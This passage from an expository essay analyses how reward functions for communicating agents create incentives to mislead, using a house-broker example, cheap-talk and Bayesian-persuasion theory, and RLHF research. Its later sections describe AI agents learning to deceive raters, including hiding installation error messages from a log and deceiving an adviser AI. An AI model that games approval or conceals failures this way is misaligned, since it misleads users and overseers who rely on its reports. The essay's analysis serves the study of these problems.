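# Reward functions for agents that communicate: how to treat influence on what others believe

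## How a message earns reward: the chain from words to beliefs to outcomes

A reward function assigns a number to what an artificial agent does, and training adjusts the agent toward behaviour that earns higher numbers. Some agents, such as chatbots, sales assistants and programs that write advertisements, act mainly by sending messages. A message changes little until somebody believes it. The designer of such an agent's reward function therefore has to decide which consequence of a message the reward should depend on, and how to treat the agent's influence on what people or other machines believe.

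The training method is usually reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation, updates its internal state, and picks an action using its policy, a rule that maps states to actions. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward, which is the total reward averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In one of the survey's examples, a system chooses which advertisement to show on a web page. The page is the state, the choice of advertisement is the action, and a click counts as reward. A click adds the same amount whether the visitor was interested or misread the advertisement.

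### Actions that work only through belief

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011), a mathematical study of how teams of agents should coordinate, separates two kinds of action. Domain-level actions change the state of the world, as when a helicopter flies to a new position. Communicative actions directly change only the beliefs of the agents who receive them. *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, 2015) illustrates much the same distinction with a coin in a locked box. Opening the box changes the world, while announcing that the coin lies heads up changes only what people within earshot believe.

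The line between physical and communicative actions is sometimes blurry in practice, as Pynadath and Tambe concede. A seller who paints over a damp patch acts physically, but the act benefits the seller by making the buyer believe the wall is dry. In the coin-box story, one agent distracts another so that she will not notice who looks inside, which shapes a belief without words. An action is communicative if it affects the world only through what a listener comes to believe, whether or not it uses language. The speaker is the agent in training, and the listener is the person or system whose beliefs the message changes.

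### The chain, and where a reward can attach

The route has five stages:

message → listener's belief → listener's action → outcome → reward

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) introduces the theory of such exchanges with an example from the philosopher David Lewis that has every link in the chain from words to beliefs to outcomes. The sexton of Old North Church in Boston hangs one lantern in the belfry if British troops set out by land and two if they set out by sea. Paul Revere sees two lanterns, believes that the troops are coming by sea, and rides to warn the countryside. Hanging the lanterns earns nothing in itself, and both men gain only if the warning matches what the troops are really doing.

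Economists call a message of this kind cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) define it as talk that does not directly affect anyone's payoff, but note that it affects payoffs indirectly because people respond to it. The speaker therefore has preferences about what the listener believes, but only because the listener will act on that belief. Pynadath and Tambe build the same idea into their reward function, which is the sum of two parts. One part scores the state of the world and the physical actions. The other scores messages and is always zero or negative, so a message can increase the total reward only by leading teammates to take better actions afterwards.

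Pynadath and Tambe prove that if agents share one reward function and sending messages carries no penalty, a team does at least as well when every agent reports everything it has observed as it would with any other way of communicating, including silence and lying. The proof depends on the shared reward function, so it doesn't cover a speaker whose reward can rise while the listener does worse. Such a speaker may have a reason to mislead.

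A designer can base the reward on the message itself, its effect on what others believe, or the outcome that follows. The reward can also depend on someone's judgment of the exchange.

| Where the reward attaches | What it scores | An everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| The message | The words themselves | A call centre marks its staff on keeping to the script |
| The belief | What the listener now thinks | A tutor earns a bonus that depends on the pupil's exam marks |
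| The action | What the listener does next | A shop assistant earns commission on each sale |
| The outcome | How things turn out | A financial adviser takes a share of the client's gains |
| A rating | Somebody's opinion of the exchange | A caller gives a helpline one to five stars |

An outcome reward is a reward for anything that follows from the listener's response, such as a sale, a vote or a good rating, so the term covers the last three rows. A designer who rewards the belief must also choose whether to score any change in what the listener thinks or only a change toward the truth.

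Most of these points appear in a single commercial system. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model to rewrite advertisers' copy. The main reward was based on the listener's action. A second model, fitted to past advertisements, scored each text by how well it was likely to do on clicks per view. The designers also penalized the message itself, subtracting an amount for every token (a word or piece of a word), because the model tended to write advertisements that were too long. The paper contrasts this method with the more common one of asking people which of two texts they prefer, which bases the reward on a rating. Brand advertising is aimed at belief, since it seeks awareness rather than an immediate response. The evaluation left out brand advertisements because clicks are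 the wrong measure for them.

They also say they used clicks as a stand-in for their true goal, purchases per view, because purchases are so rare that the figure is very noisy. Designers of other systems face the same tradeoff. A reward further along the chain is closer to what its designer cares about, but it arrives later and depends more on things other than the message. Beliefs are hard to reward because nobody can observe them directly, so the designer needs some way to find out what the listener thinks.

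Even a speaker with no selfish aim will choose different words depending on what is rewarded. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated an expert who teaches a novice to pick mushrooms. Earlier models of communication scored the speaker on whether the listener ended up with true beliefs, but this one used the value of the mushrooms the novice then picked. When only the current patch counted, the expert often gave a direct instruction or exaggerated how good a feature was, because that was enough to secure the right pick. As more unknown patches counted, the expert came to favor truthful descriptions, which stay useful in other patches. Related simulations in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) included speakers who consider both the listener's beliefs and actions, and look for the beliefs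 most likely to lead to valuable actions.

### Bayes' rule

To follow a message along the chain, one needs a rule for how it changes a belief. A belief, in this setting, is a set of probabilities that the listener gives to possible states of the world. The probabilities before the message are the prior and those after it are the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior for a state ∝ prior for that state × probability that the speaker would send this message in that state

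The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, the listener calculates the products for all states and divides each by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one.

The second factor determines how much a message shifts the listener's odds between states. If the listener thinks the speaker is nine times as likely to send the message in one state as in another, the odds between the two states shift ninefold. If the listener thinks the message is equally likely in every state, the belief does not change. The listener cannot observe this factor and has to make assumptions about the speaker. Naive and strategic listeners make different assumptions, so they can apply the same rule and reach different beliefs.

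A naive listener takes messages as mostly true, whatever the speaker stands to gain. The purest version is the "literal listener" that Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) start from in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*. This listener rules out every state in which the message would be false and keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining states unchanged. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use a naive listener who assigns probability 1 − ε, where ε is small, to any fact the speaker states, and then takes whichever action looks best under the new belief. In one of their test conversations, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house.

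### A broker, a buyer and a house

We can compare reward functions using a simpler house sale. A broker knows whether a house is sound or defective. The buyer doesn't know, and initially assigns a probability of 0.4 to it being sound. Buying a sound house is worth +1 to the buyer, buying a defective one is worth −1, and not buying is worth 0. The broker can say "sound" or "defective".

If the buyer's belief that the house is sound is p, then buying has an expected value of

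p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is zero when p = 0.5 and positive above it, so the buyer buys when the belief is at least 0.5 (by convention, the buyer buys in a tie). At the prior of 0.4, the expected value is −0.2, so the buyer does not buy if the broker says nothing.

Now let the buyer be naive, and treat the broker's report as right with probability 0.9. On this assumption a sound house draws the report "sound" nine times in ten, and a defective house draws it one time in ten. After hearing "sound", the buyer's belief is

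(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.857

After hearing "defective", the two error rates change places:

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.04 / 0.58 ≈ 0.069

A single word determines whether the buyer buys. Under the first belief, the expected value is about +0.71, well above the threshold, so the buyer buys. Under the second, it is about −0.86, far below the threshold, so the buyer declines.

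The 0.9 in these calculations is the buyer's assumption, regardless of what the broker does. A broker who calls every house sound will produce a belief of 0.857 each time, whether the house is sound or defective.

A strategic listener allows for the speaker's motives, which in the sums means replacing the 0.9 with an estimate of how this particular broker behaves. Suppose the buyer thinks that the broker always calls a sound house "sound", and calls a defective one "sound" with probability q. After hearing "sound", the belief is

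0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q)

If q is one half, this comes to 0.571 and the buyer still buys. If q is 1, the broker says "sound" whatever the facts, so the buyer's belief stays at 0.4.

### How listeners judge a speaker's motives

The estimate of q has to come from somewhere, and psychologists have modelled how a listener might form one. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, use a model in which the listener imagines a speaker choosing words for their effect on someone who takes them literally. The imagined speaker values each result by

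λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's gain)

where λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely generous one. The listener then works backward from the words to the facts that would have made such a speaker choose them. A recommendation from a friend with nothing to gain moves the belief a long way. The same words from a stranger on commission move it less.

Reasoning like this can even make a message move belief away from what its sender wants. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) reports a game with 723 participants in which a judge had to say whether five hidden sticks were, on average, longer or shorter than five inches. A contestant who could see all the sticks showed the judge just one, and earned a reward if the judge gave a particular verdict, such as "longer". A six-inch stick is, by itself, mild evidence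 for "longer", but a contestant with an eight-inch stick would surely have shown that one instead. Among the 67% of participants who expected contestants to show their strongest stick, weak evidence moved belief away from the contestant's preferred verdict, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. Among the other 33%, the average stayed at 50.1. All the participants knew what the contestants stood to gain, so knowing a speaker's incentive is not enough to make all listeners equally strategic.

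Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. People do react to incentives. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a study in which scientific research lost credibility once people learned that it was privately funded. But Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to question each other's statements less than game theory suggests they should. One reason may be that judging motives takes effort. People cannot work out everyone's motives in a large network of contacts, as *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) notes, and a common shortcut is to treat messages as independent and truthful.

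The stock market has both kinds of listener. Analysts' recommendations tend to be too favourable, especially when the analyst has a connection with the stock's underwriter, the bank that brings a company's shares to market. Malmendier and Shanthikumar's *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* compares how large and small traders on the New York Stock Exchange responded. Large traders, mostly institutions, showed no unusual reaction to a "buy" and sold on a "hold", as if they had marked each recommendation down a step. Small traders bought on a "buy" and did nothing on a "hold", whether or not the analyst had a connection with the underwriter, and earned abnormally poor returns as a result.

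Software that evaluates messages on a person's behalf can account for a speaker's incentives in one setting and largely fail to do so in another. Wu and colleagues gave language models short scenarios in finance, real estate and medicine that stated who was recommending what and how much money they stood to make. Models without a separate reasoning step discounted the interested sources much as people do, with a correlation above 0.9 between their judgements and human ones. The researchers also tested 300 real sponsored passages from YouTube videos, where the incentive is surrounded by much other talk. There, the language models' judgements barely matched the predictions of a model of a vigilant listener, with correlations below 0.2. A prompt that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives improved the match substantially.

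## Why a reward for outcomes gives the speaker a reason to mislead

An outcome reward does not depend on how the speaker brought the outcome about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls such objectives consequentialist and contrasts them with deontological objectives, which score the agent's actions directly. Consequentialist objectives are appealing because a designer can reward a result without knowing how to achieve it. For example, an estate agency can reward a program for each house sold without knowing what the program should say to buyers. But the program then has to work out what to say, and if false reports sell more houses than true ones, it gets more reward by making false reports.

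### The path from message to reward

Causal influence diagrams are a tool for checking whether a reward gives an agent a reason to influence something. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines such a diagram as a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for its reward, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow means that the first node directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it decides.

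For a broker who earns a commission on each sale, the diagram is a single line:

condition of the house → broker's report → buyer's belief → purchase → commission

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when controlling that variable is a way to gain reward. Everitt and colleagues define this by comparing two expected rewards. The incentive exists over a variable X if, under every optimal policy,

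E[U with X as decision d would make it] ≠ E[U]

where U is the total reward. On the left, X takes the value that some other decision d would have given it, while the agent's actual decision still determines everything else.

The earlier example of the naive buyer meets this test. Suppose the broker calls a defective house "sound", but the buyer's belief is 0.069, as it would be if the broker had said "defective", instead of 0.857. The buyer then declines, and the broker loses the commission. Since changing only the buyer's belief changes the broker's reward, the broker has an instrumental control incentive over that belief.

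Everitt and colleagues also prove a criterion that requires no numbers. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least one way of filling in the numbers. If there is no such path, the incentive is ruled out, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible. The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and its accuracy depends on how well the designer knows what causes what.

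The report affects the commission through the buyer's belief, even though the reward function counts only sales. Rewards based on clicks, votes or ratings work the same way, as long as the listener's beliefs affect them. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a recommender system chooses posts, the posts affect a user's opinions, and the opinions affect clicks. The system might show posts that provoke strong emotions because it is easier to predict what an emotional user will click on. By contrast, a reward for sticking to a script depends only on the words. The words may still change what a customer believes, but this side effect doesn't change the reward, so the speaker has no instrumental control incentive over the belief.

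A single message is enough to create the incentive. In an article from a series on the causal foundations of AI safety, Ward, Everitt and colleagues note that people normally read a social media post before deciding whether to "like" it, so the post can affect the mood in which they decide. This effect is stronger over long interactions, but training an agent to care only about the current exchange doesn't remove the incentive.

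Giving the listener an adviser does not remove the speaker's reason to mislead. Ward and colleagues consider a second AI system that points out errors and warns a human rater about attempts at manipulation. This may make the rater harder to fool, but the agent's behaviour still affects its reward through the rater's preferences. The agent now also has an incentive to deceive the adviser.

### When influence leaves the listener worse off

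An incentive to control what someone believes is not a fault in itself, since even an honest broker on commission gains when the buyer believes a true report. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) separates harmful from helpful influence by its effect on the other party.

Ward considers games in which several players each have their own decisions and rewards. A player has an influence incentive over a variable if the variable would have been different had that player not acted optimally, however well the others responded. When the variable is another player's action, Ward calls this a manipulation incentive if the influence lowers the other player's utility and a cooperation incentive if it raises it.

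Ward illustrates the definition with a vaccine game. Two humans, each with an AI assistant, want different proportions of two types of vaccine. Each assistant shares its human's reward function but doesn't know which proportions that human prefers. The humans can state their preferences, everyone sees everyone else's actions, and the assistants then make the vaccines. One assistant can poison the other human, who then gives no feedback. The second assistant never learns what its human wanted, so it makes different vaccines than it otherwise would, which benefits the first assistant.

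Poisoning someone is not communication, but the poisoner gains only because the other assistant is left without information. A lie that led the other human to state the wrong preference could have the same effect.

Slides for an earlier talk by Ward (2021) give a graphical version of the definition, which requires two paths. One runs from the manipulator's decision through the target's decision to the manipulator's reward, and the other runs from the manipulator's decision to the target's reward. Helpful influence produces the same two paths, so distinguishing a manipulator from a good adviser also requires knowing how much the target gains or loses.

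Manipulation also makes outcomes less informative to the designer. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make a target behave in any way it likes, and doesn't care which targets behave in which way, then an observer can learn nothing about the target's preferences from the target's behaviour. This holds even without any manipulation, provided the observer can't rule it out. Ward notes that manipulators have less power than this in practice, so less information is lost. Still, a designer who treats every sale as evidence of a satisfied customer is assuming that the agent didn't manipulate the customer into buying.

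### One point per sale

In the house example, as before, four in ten houses are sound, and a purchase is worth +1 to the buyer if the house is sound and −1 if it isn't. Suppose that training gives the broker 1 point for each sale and nothing otherwise, and that the buyer is naive.

| Broker's policy | Broker's average reward | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "defective" | 0 | 0 |
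| Tell the truth | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Always say "sound" | 1 | −0.2 |

A truthful broker sells only the sound houses. A broker who always says "sound" sells every house, and the buyer's average gain is

0.4 × (+1) + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2

Even a broker who picks a word at random earns more than a truthful one.

If the broker calls every sound house "sound", and calls a defective one "sound" with probability q, the broker earns 0.4 + 0.6q and the buyer gains 0.4 − 0.6q. Any increase in q raises the broker's reward and lowers the buyer's gain by the same amount. A training method that makes small changes to the policy and keeps those that increase reward will therefore push q all the way to 1, where the broker calls every house sound. This can happen even if the broker has no concept of deceiving the buyer, because training reinforces whatever reports come before sales.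 Experiments that trained language models on approval, sales or votes have found shifts in the same direction.

Marklund and colleagues prove a much more general result. Under their conditions, almost any fixed consequentialist objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to a catastrophic outcome, whereas simple or random behaviour is safe. The house example is a mild case of harm that grows with competence, since the buyer loses 0.1 on average with the coin-tossing broker and 0.2 with the fully trained one.

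### A broker who can commit to a rule

These losses depend on the buyer's naivety. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study what a speaker can gain from a listener who knows the speaker's goal. In their model, the speaker first chooses a signal, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state of the world. The listener sees the rule, and the speaker must follow it and can't distort or hide the result. Economists call this ability to bind oneself commitment.

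The main example in "Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) is a prosecutor who wants to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge initially thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, and convicts if the probability reaches at least 50%. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation finds against every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, and the judge then convicts 60% of the time. The judge has no reason to decide differently, even knowing that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions.

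The broker can do the same. Suppose the broker publishes the value of q, the chance that a defective house gets the word "sound", and has to keep to it. The buyer then buys after hearing "sound" if

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q) ≥ 0.5

which is true as long as q is at most two thirds. The broker earns more from a higher q, and so sets it at exactly two thirds. The share of houses sold is then

0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8

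No other rule sells more. If the buyer uses Bayes' rule and knows how the broker behaves, the buyer's beliefs after the report must average 0.4, the prior. Each sale requires a belief of at least 0.5. If s is the share of houses sold, 0.5 × s can't exceed 0.4, so s can't exceed 0.8. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, against such a listener, a speaker who can commit to a rule gains at least as much as in any other communication game. The broker who always said "sound" beat this limit only because the naive buyer's average belief was 0.857 when just 40% of the houses were sound.

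The shape of the reward determines how much of the truth the broker reveals. Kamenica and Gentzkow plot the speaker's expected reward against the listener's belief. If the curve bends upward throughout (is convex), full disclosure is best for the speaker, and if it bends downward (is concave), silence is best. A commission is neither, because it is zero when the buyer's belief that the house is sound is below 0.5 and jumps to 1 at that point. The broker therefore does best by mixing truth with falsehood, so that the buyer either becomes certain that the house is defective and declines, or reaches a belief of exactly 0.5 and is only just willing to buy.

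The buyer's average gain is 0.4 − 0.6 × 2/3 = 0, the same as if the broker had said nothing and 0.4 less than under truthful reporting. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a firm that designs a product trial in this way. The trial separates people who are sure the product is not for them from people who are just positive enough to buy, and the firm captures all the consumers' surplus. Whether the broker's influence counts as manipulation in Ward's sense depends on whether the buyer's outcome is compared with truthful reporting, which would be better for the buyer, or with silence, which would be no better.

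Real speakers sometimes have this kind of commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention prosecutors, who must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused, and drug companies, which must register a trial's design before gathering data. A software maker that offers a free trial cannot misreport the result, because customers see it for themselves. Reputation can also replace a formal rule. According to *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), earlier work shows that a speaker who cares about reputation can come close to the payoff it would get with commitment under some conditions, though in other models it usually falls short.

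A speaker may be only partly committed to a rule, and so able to break it some of the time. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a central bank whose messages become less persuasive as it weakens, because firms no longer take them at face value. Similarly, suppose the broker's published rule governs two thirds of reports, and in the other third the broker says whatever sells. Under the old rule, the broker would now call defective houses "sound" seven times in nine. A buyer who heard "sound" would put the probability that the house is sound at about 0.46, and nothing would sell. The broker can restore sales to 80% by publishing a stricter rule of calling only half of defective houses "sound". But once the rule governs fewer than a third of reports, no rule is strict enough, and sales fall from 80% to zero.

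### A broker who cannot commit

In most conversations, the speaker does not publish a rule beforehand for what to report. The broker sees the house and then says whatever earns the most points, which is the usual setting for cheap talk. The broker would not follow the two-thirds rule here, because it requires calling a third of the defective houses "defective", which earns nothing, when calling them "sound" would earn 1 point each. The broker will therefore say "sound" every time. The buyer expects this, so the report doesn't change the buyer's beliefs and no house sells.

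A cleverer code wouldn't help. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) describes a result by Lipnowski and Ravid about speakers whose preferences do not depend on the state of the world, such as a broker who wants to sell every house. In equilibrium, where each side is doing its best given what the other does, every message the speaker uses must bring the same expected reward, because the speaker would stop using any message that brought less.

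If some message sometimes leads to a sale, every message in use must be equally likely to lead to one, so the buyer's belief must be at least 0.5 after each. That is impossible, because the buyer's beliefs have to average 0.4. Messages might still carry a little information, but never enough to get the buyer to buy.

The broker suffers from this too. A truthful broker whom the buyer could trust would sell 40% of the houses and earn 0.4, while one who could commit to a rule would earn 0.8. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) proves that when the speaker's preferences don't depend on the state, then outside special borderline cases, commitment is valuable if and only if the committed speaker gains from randomising. The broker does gain, because the best rule without randomising is to tell the truth, which sells half as many houses as the two-thirds rule.

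### How far scepticism protects the listener

A buyer who understands the broker's motives doesn't lose money on average, but doesn't benefit from the broker's knowledge either. The buyer's scepticism prevents bad purchases but also some good ones, so the buyer's gain is zero instead of the 0.4 that an honest report would have given.

With more options, the listener can sometimes keep part of the benefit. Steg and colleagues analyse a game in which the listener has three possible responses. Suppose an assistant advises a customer who can buy product A, buy product B or leave the shop without buying. Each product is equally likely to be the right one. The right product is worth 4 to the customer, the wrong one is worth 0, and leaving is worth 3. The assistant earns a commission of 1 on product A and 2 on product B, whichever one suits the customer. Without advice, the customer leaves.

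In one equilibrium, the assistant recommends B to every customer whom B suits and to a third of those whom A suits. It recommends A to the rest, all of whom A suits, and they buy it. A customer who hears "B" thinks there is a 75% chance that B is right, so buying is worth the same as leaving, and the customer buys half the time. The assistant therefore expects a commission of 1 from either recommendation and has no reason to prefer one. Customers average 3⅓, compared with 3 without advice and 4 with honest advice. They are protected because they follow the more profitable recommendation less often.

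Listeners can also gain by committing in advance to how they will respond. Suppose the broker has to publish a rule, and the buyer first announces that they will buy only at a belief of at least 0.8, instead of 0.5. The broker can now call at most one in six defective houses "sound". Half of all houses sell, and the buyer's average gain rises from 0 to 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if both sides can commit, the listener can force full disclosure by threatening to take the speaker's least favourite action whenever any doubt remains. This threat is hard to carry out, because the buyer in this example would have to refuse a house at a belief of 0.7, when buying it would bring an expected gain of 0.4.

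All these calculations assume that the listener can list the possible states of the world and assign them probabilities. In *Bayesian persuasion*, Tadepalli expects that defining the set of states will be practically impossible in most cases. A buyer who has never heard of subsidence can't give it a probability, or notice when the broker leaves it out.

### When the speaker shares the listener's interests

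The incentive to mislead comes from the gap between what the two sides want, so a designer can weaken it by giving the speaker a stake in the listener's welfare. Take the weighting λ from the model of vigilant listeners, and let the broker's reward be

λ × (buyer's gain) + (1 − λ) × (1 point per sale)

Selling a sound house earns the broker 1 point whatever the value of λ, the broker's stake in the buyer's welfare. Selling a defective house earns (1 − λ) − λ, or 1 − 2λ. If λ is below one half, the broker still wants to sell every house, and the argument about cheap talk applies unchanged. If λ is above one half, selling a defective house earns a negative reward, so the broker does best by telling the truth, and the buyer can believe the report without any published rule.

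The change is more gradual when the listener can respond by degrees. In the classic model of cheap talk, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the speaker knows a number and sends a message, and the listener chooses an action in response. In equilibrium, the speaker in effect divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true number. (Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem was right.) If the speaker and listener settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals, then under further assumptions the listener does better as their preferences become more similar.

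Suppose a house has a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants to bid exactly that value, and the broker wants a bid 0.1 higher. The buyer would expect the broker to exaggerate, so the broker can't credibly report the exact value but can credibly say whether it is above or below 0.3. The buyer then bids the middle of the interval, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When the value is exactly 0.3, the broker would like a bid of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so the broker has no reason to misreport values on either side of 0.3. If the broker wants bids to be too high by 0.25 or more, no such dividing line exists and the broker's reports convey no information.

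Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when a speaker can commit to a signal, bringing its preferences closer to the listener's may make its best signal reveal more or less. It may reveal less because a well-disposed listener needs less persuading. In one of their examples, a lobbyist can pay for a study to influence a politician. The policy the lobbyist wants is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed target. The lobbyist pays for a study that reveals everything if the socially best policy has more than half the weight, and commissions no study if it has less than half, regardless of how extreme the fixed target is.

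Ward also suggests aligning interests by having each agent assume that all humans want similar things. An agent still learning what its own human wants could then learn from other people's free choices, and would lose that information by manipulating them. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah objected that this works only until the agent has learned enough, after which it would start to manipulate. Ward agreed this was a problem, and had also noted that the assumption might be false.

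### How people respond to interested speakers

In cheap-talk experiments, senders reveal less and receivers rely less on what they hear as their interests diverge, as theory predicts. But *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2005) reports that senders' messages were consistently more informative than in even the most informative equilibrium, and that receivers relied on them more than that equilibrium predicts. Among people, this extra trust is partly justified, because many senders are more honest than their incentives require. An agent trained only on sales has no such extra honesty, so a listener who trusts it as much as a person is closer to the naive buyer.

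People also respond to commitment, though imperfectly. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports an experiment with two sets of rules, one that let senders lie and one that allowed only verifiable messages. In theory, commitment should have opposite effects in the two cases. If senders can lie, commitment makes messages more informative, because without it nobody would believe them. If messages are verifiable, receivers treat silence as bad news, so senders reveal everything unless commitment allows them to hold something back. Participants moved in the predicted directions, but some senders behaved as if they hadn't noticed how much commitment they had, revealing too little when they could lie and too much when they couldn't.

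Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest a way to recognise naive listeners in practice. A rational listener may gain nothing from persuasion but shouldn't lose by it on average, so if persuasion systematically harms listeners, limited rationality is a likely explanation. The small traders who followed analysts' "buy" recommendations and earned poor returns fit this description. Industry-funded studies may be another sign, since they often favour the industry more than independent studies do. In the lobbying example, a slanted study would be a waste of money if the politician were fully rational. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that the intended audience may not be fully rational, but they allow that the lobbyists may be unable to commit to honest reporting, or may have different payoffs from those in the example.

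Real audiences probably contain both naive and strategic listeners, as Barnett and colleagues found in the stick game. Suppose that a third of house buyers are naive, and that the broker can't tell which ones. If the broker can't commit to a reporting policy, the strategic buyers never buy. The broker then sells to a third of all buyers by always saying "sound", but to only 13% by telling the truth. Lying sells more houses however few naive buyers there are, so the strategic buyers' caution doesn't protect the naive ones. If the strategic buyers can check the broker's record and trust a broker who has always been honest, telling the truth sells 40% of the houses, compared with 33% for constant lying. But a broker whose record shows false reports on exactly two thirds of defective houses would still sell 80%.

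## What language models learned when rewarded for approval, sales or votes

Many companies train chatbots on approval, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and its predictions become the chatbot's reward. Raters can only score what they believe happened, so a false belief that pleases them raises the reward as much as a true one would.

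In the house sale, suppose the naive buyer rates the broker at the end of the conversation by the gain the buyer then expects. A buyer who hears "sound" expects to gain 0.714, and one who hears "defective" walks away and expects 0. A truthful broker's rating averages 0.4 × 0.714, or about 0.29, while the rating of a broker who always says "sound" averages 0.714. But on average, the truthful broker's buyers actually gain 0.4 and the other broker's buyers lose 0.2.

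### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse approval from raters who see only part of an agent's work. In their examples, an agent installs software on a user's computer and the rater reads a log of the results. The rater forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer whichever of two logs has the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. The agent therefore learns to maximise the apparent value of its work, which is the value a rater expects after reading the log. On average,

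apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing the agent's policy with the policy that is truly best. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the work more than they would under the best policy, and its apparent value is higher. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the work less, but its true value is lower because the agent gives up something useful to make a good impression. Their example is a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

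They prove that if the log depends in a fixed way on what happened, at least one of these failures occurs whenever training selects a policy other than the truly best one. This follows from the equation, because the selected policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best one, so overestimation must have risen or underestimation must have fallen.

In one example, the agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. The attempt may fail, and the agent can add a command that hides error messages. A visible failure is 5 points worse for the user than no attempt, and a hidden failure is 5 + r points worse, where r is the extra harm of hiding it. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to no attempt. The log then looks p × (5 + r) points worse than no attempt, so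 hiding a failure pays if

p × (5 + r) < 5, or p < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, the threshold is five sixths, so a rater who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure still teaches the agent to conceal failures. Hiding doesn't lower the agent's reward when the installation works, because a success produces the same log either way. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on this task, the agents switched between hiding and honest logging exactly at the threshold the formula gives.

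A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the CUDA installation is so likely to fail that the agent should stop after installing the driver. Stopping leaves no CUDA output in the log, which the rater takes as a sign of concealment. The agent then gets a higher rating for attempting the installation with full logging and failing than for correctly stopping.

Ratings would be right on average if the rater knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, just as the strategic house buyer's beliefs average out to the true share of sound houses. Lang and colleagues call such a rater unrealistic, since the rater would have to know how the agent behaves before rating it.

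### Modelling what the rater believed

A designer who knows what raters believe after seeing each log can try to correct for those beliefs. The training program then searches for values that would explain the raters' choices given what they believed, instead of assuming that they saw everything. Lang and colleagues tested this on four small cases in which standard RLHF had produced the wrong behaviour, and the correction led to the best policy in three.

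The correction can fail because different sets of values may lead to identical choices. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is. A program could assign a high value to success with suppressed errors and a low value to ordinary success, and no further feedback would contradict it. This ambiguity explains the one case that stayed wrong. It was also present in one of the three successes, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

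Without this ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the values the program infers. But the designer still needs a model of each rater's beliefs, and people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complicated system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only the features that matter to the rater. They also suggest combining cheap ratings with some expensive ones from raters who see everything, or letting raters question the agent.

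Their analysis leaves out agents that report on their own results, such as a program that manages someone's savings and assures them the balance is growing. Agents in conversation normally report on their own results, because they write much of the evidence that the rater will use.

### Thumbs-up from simulated users

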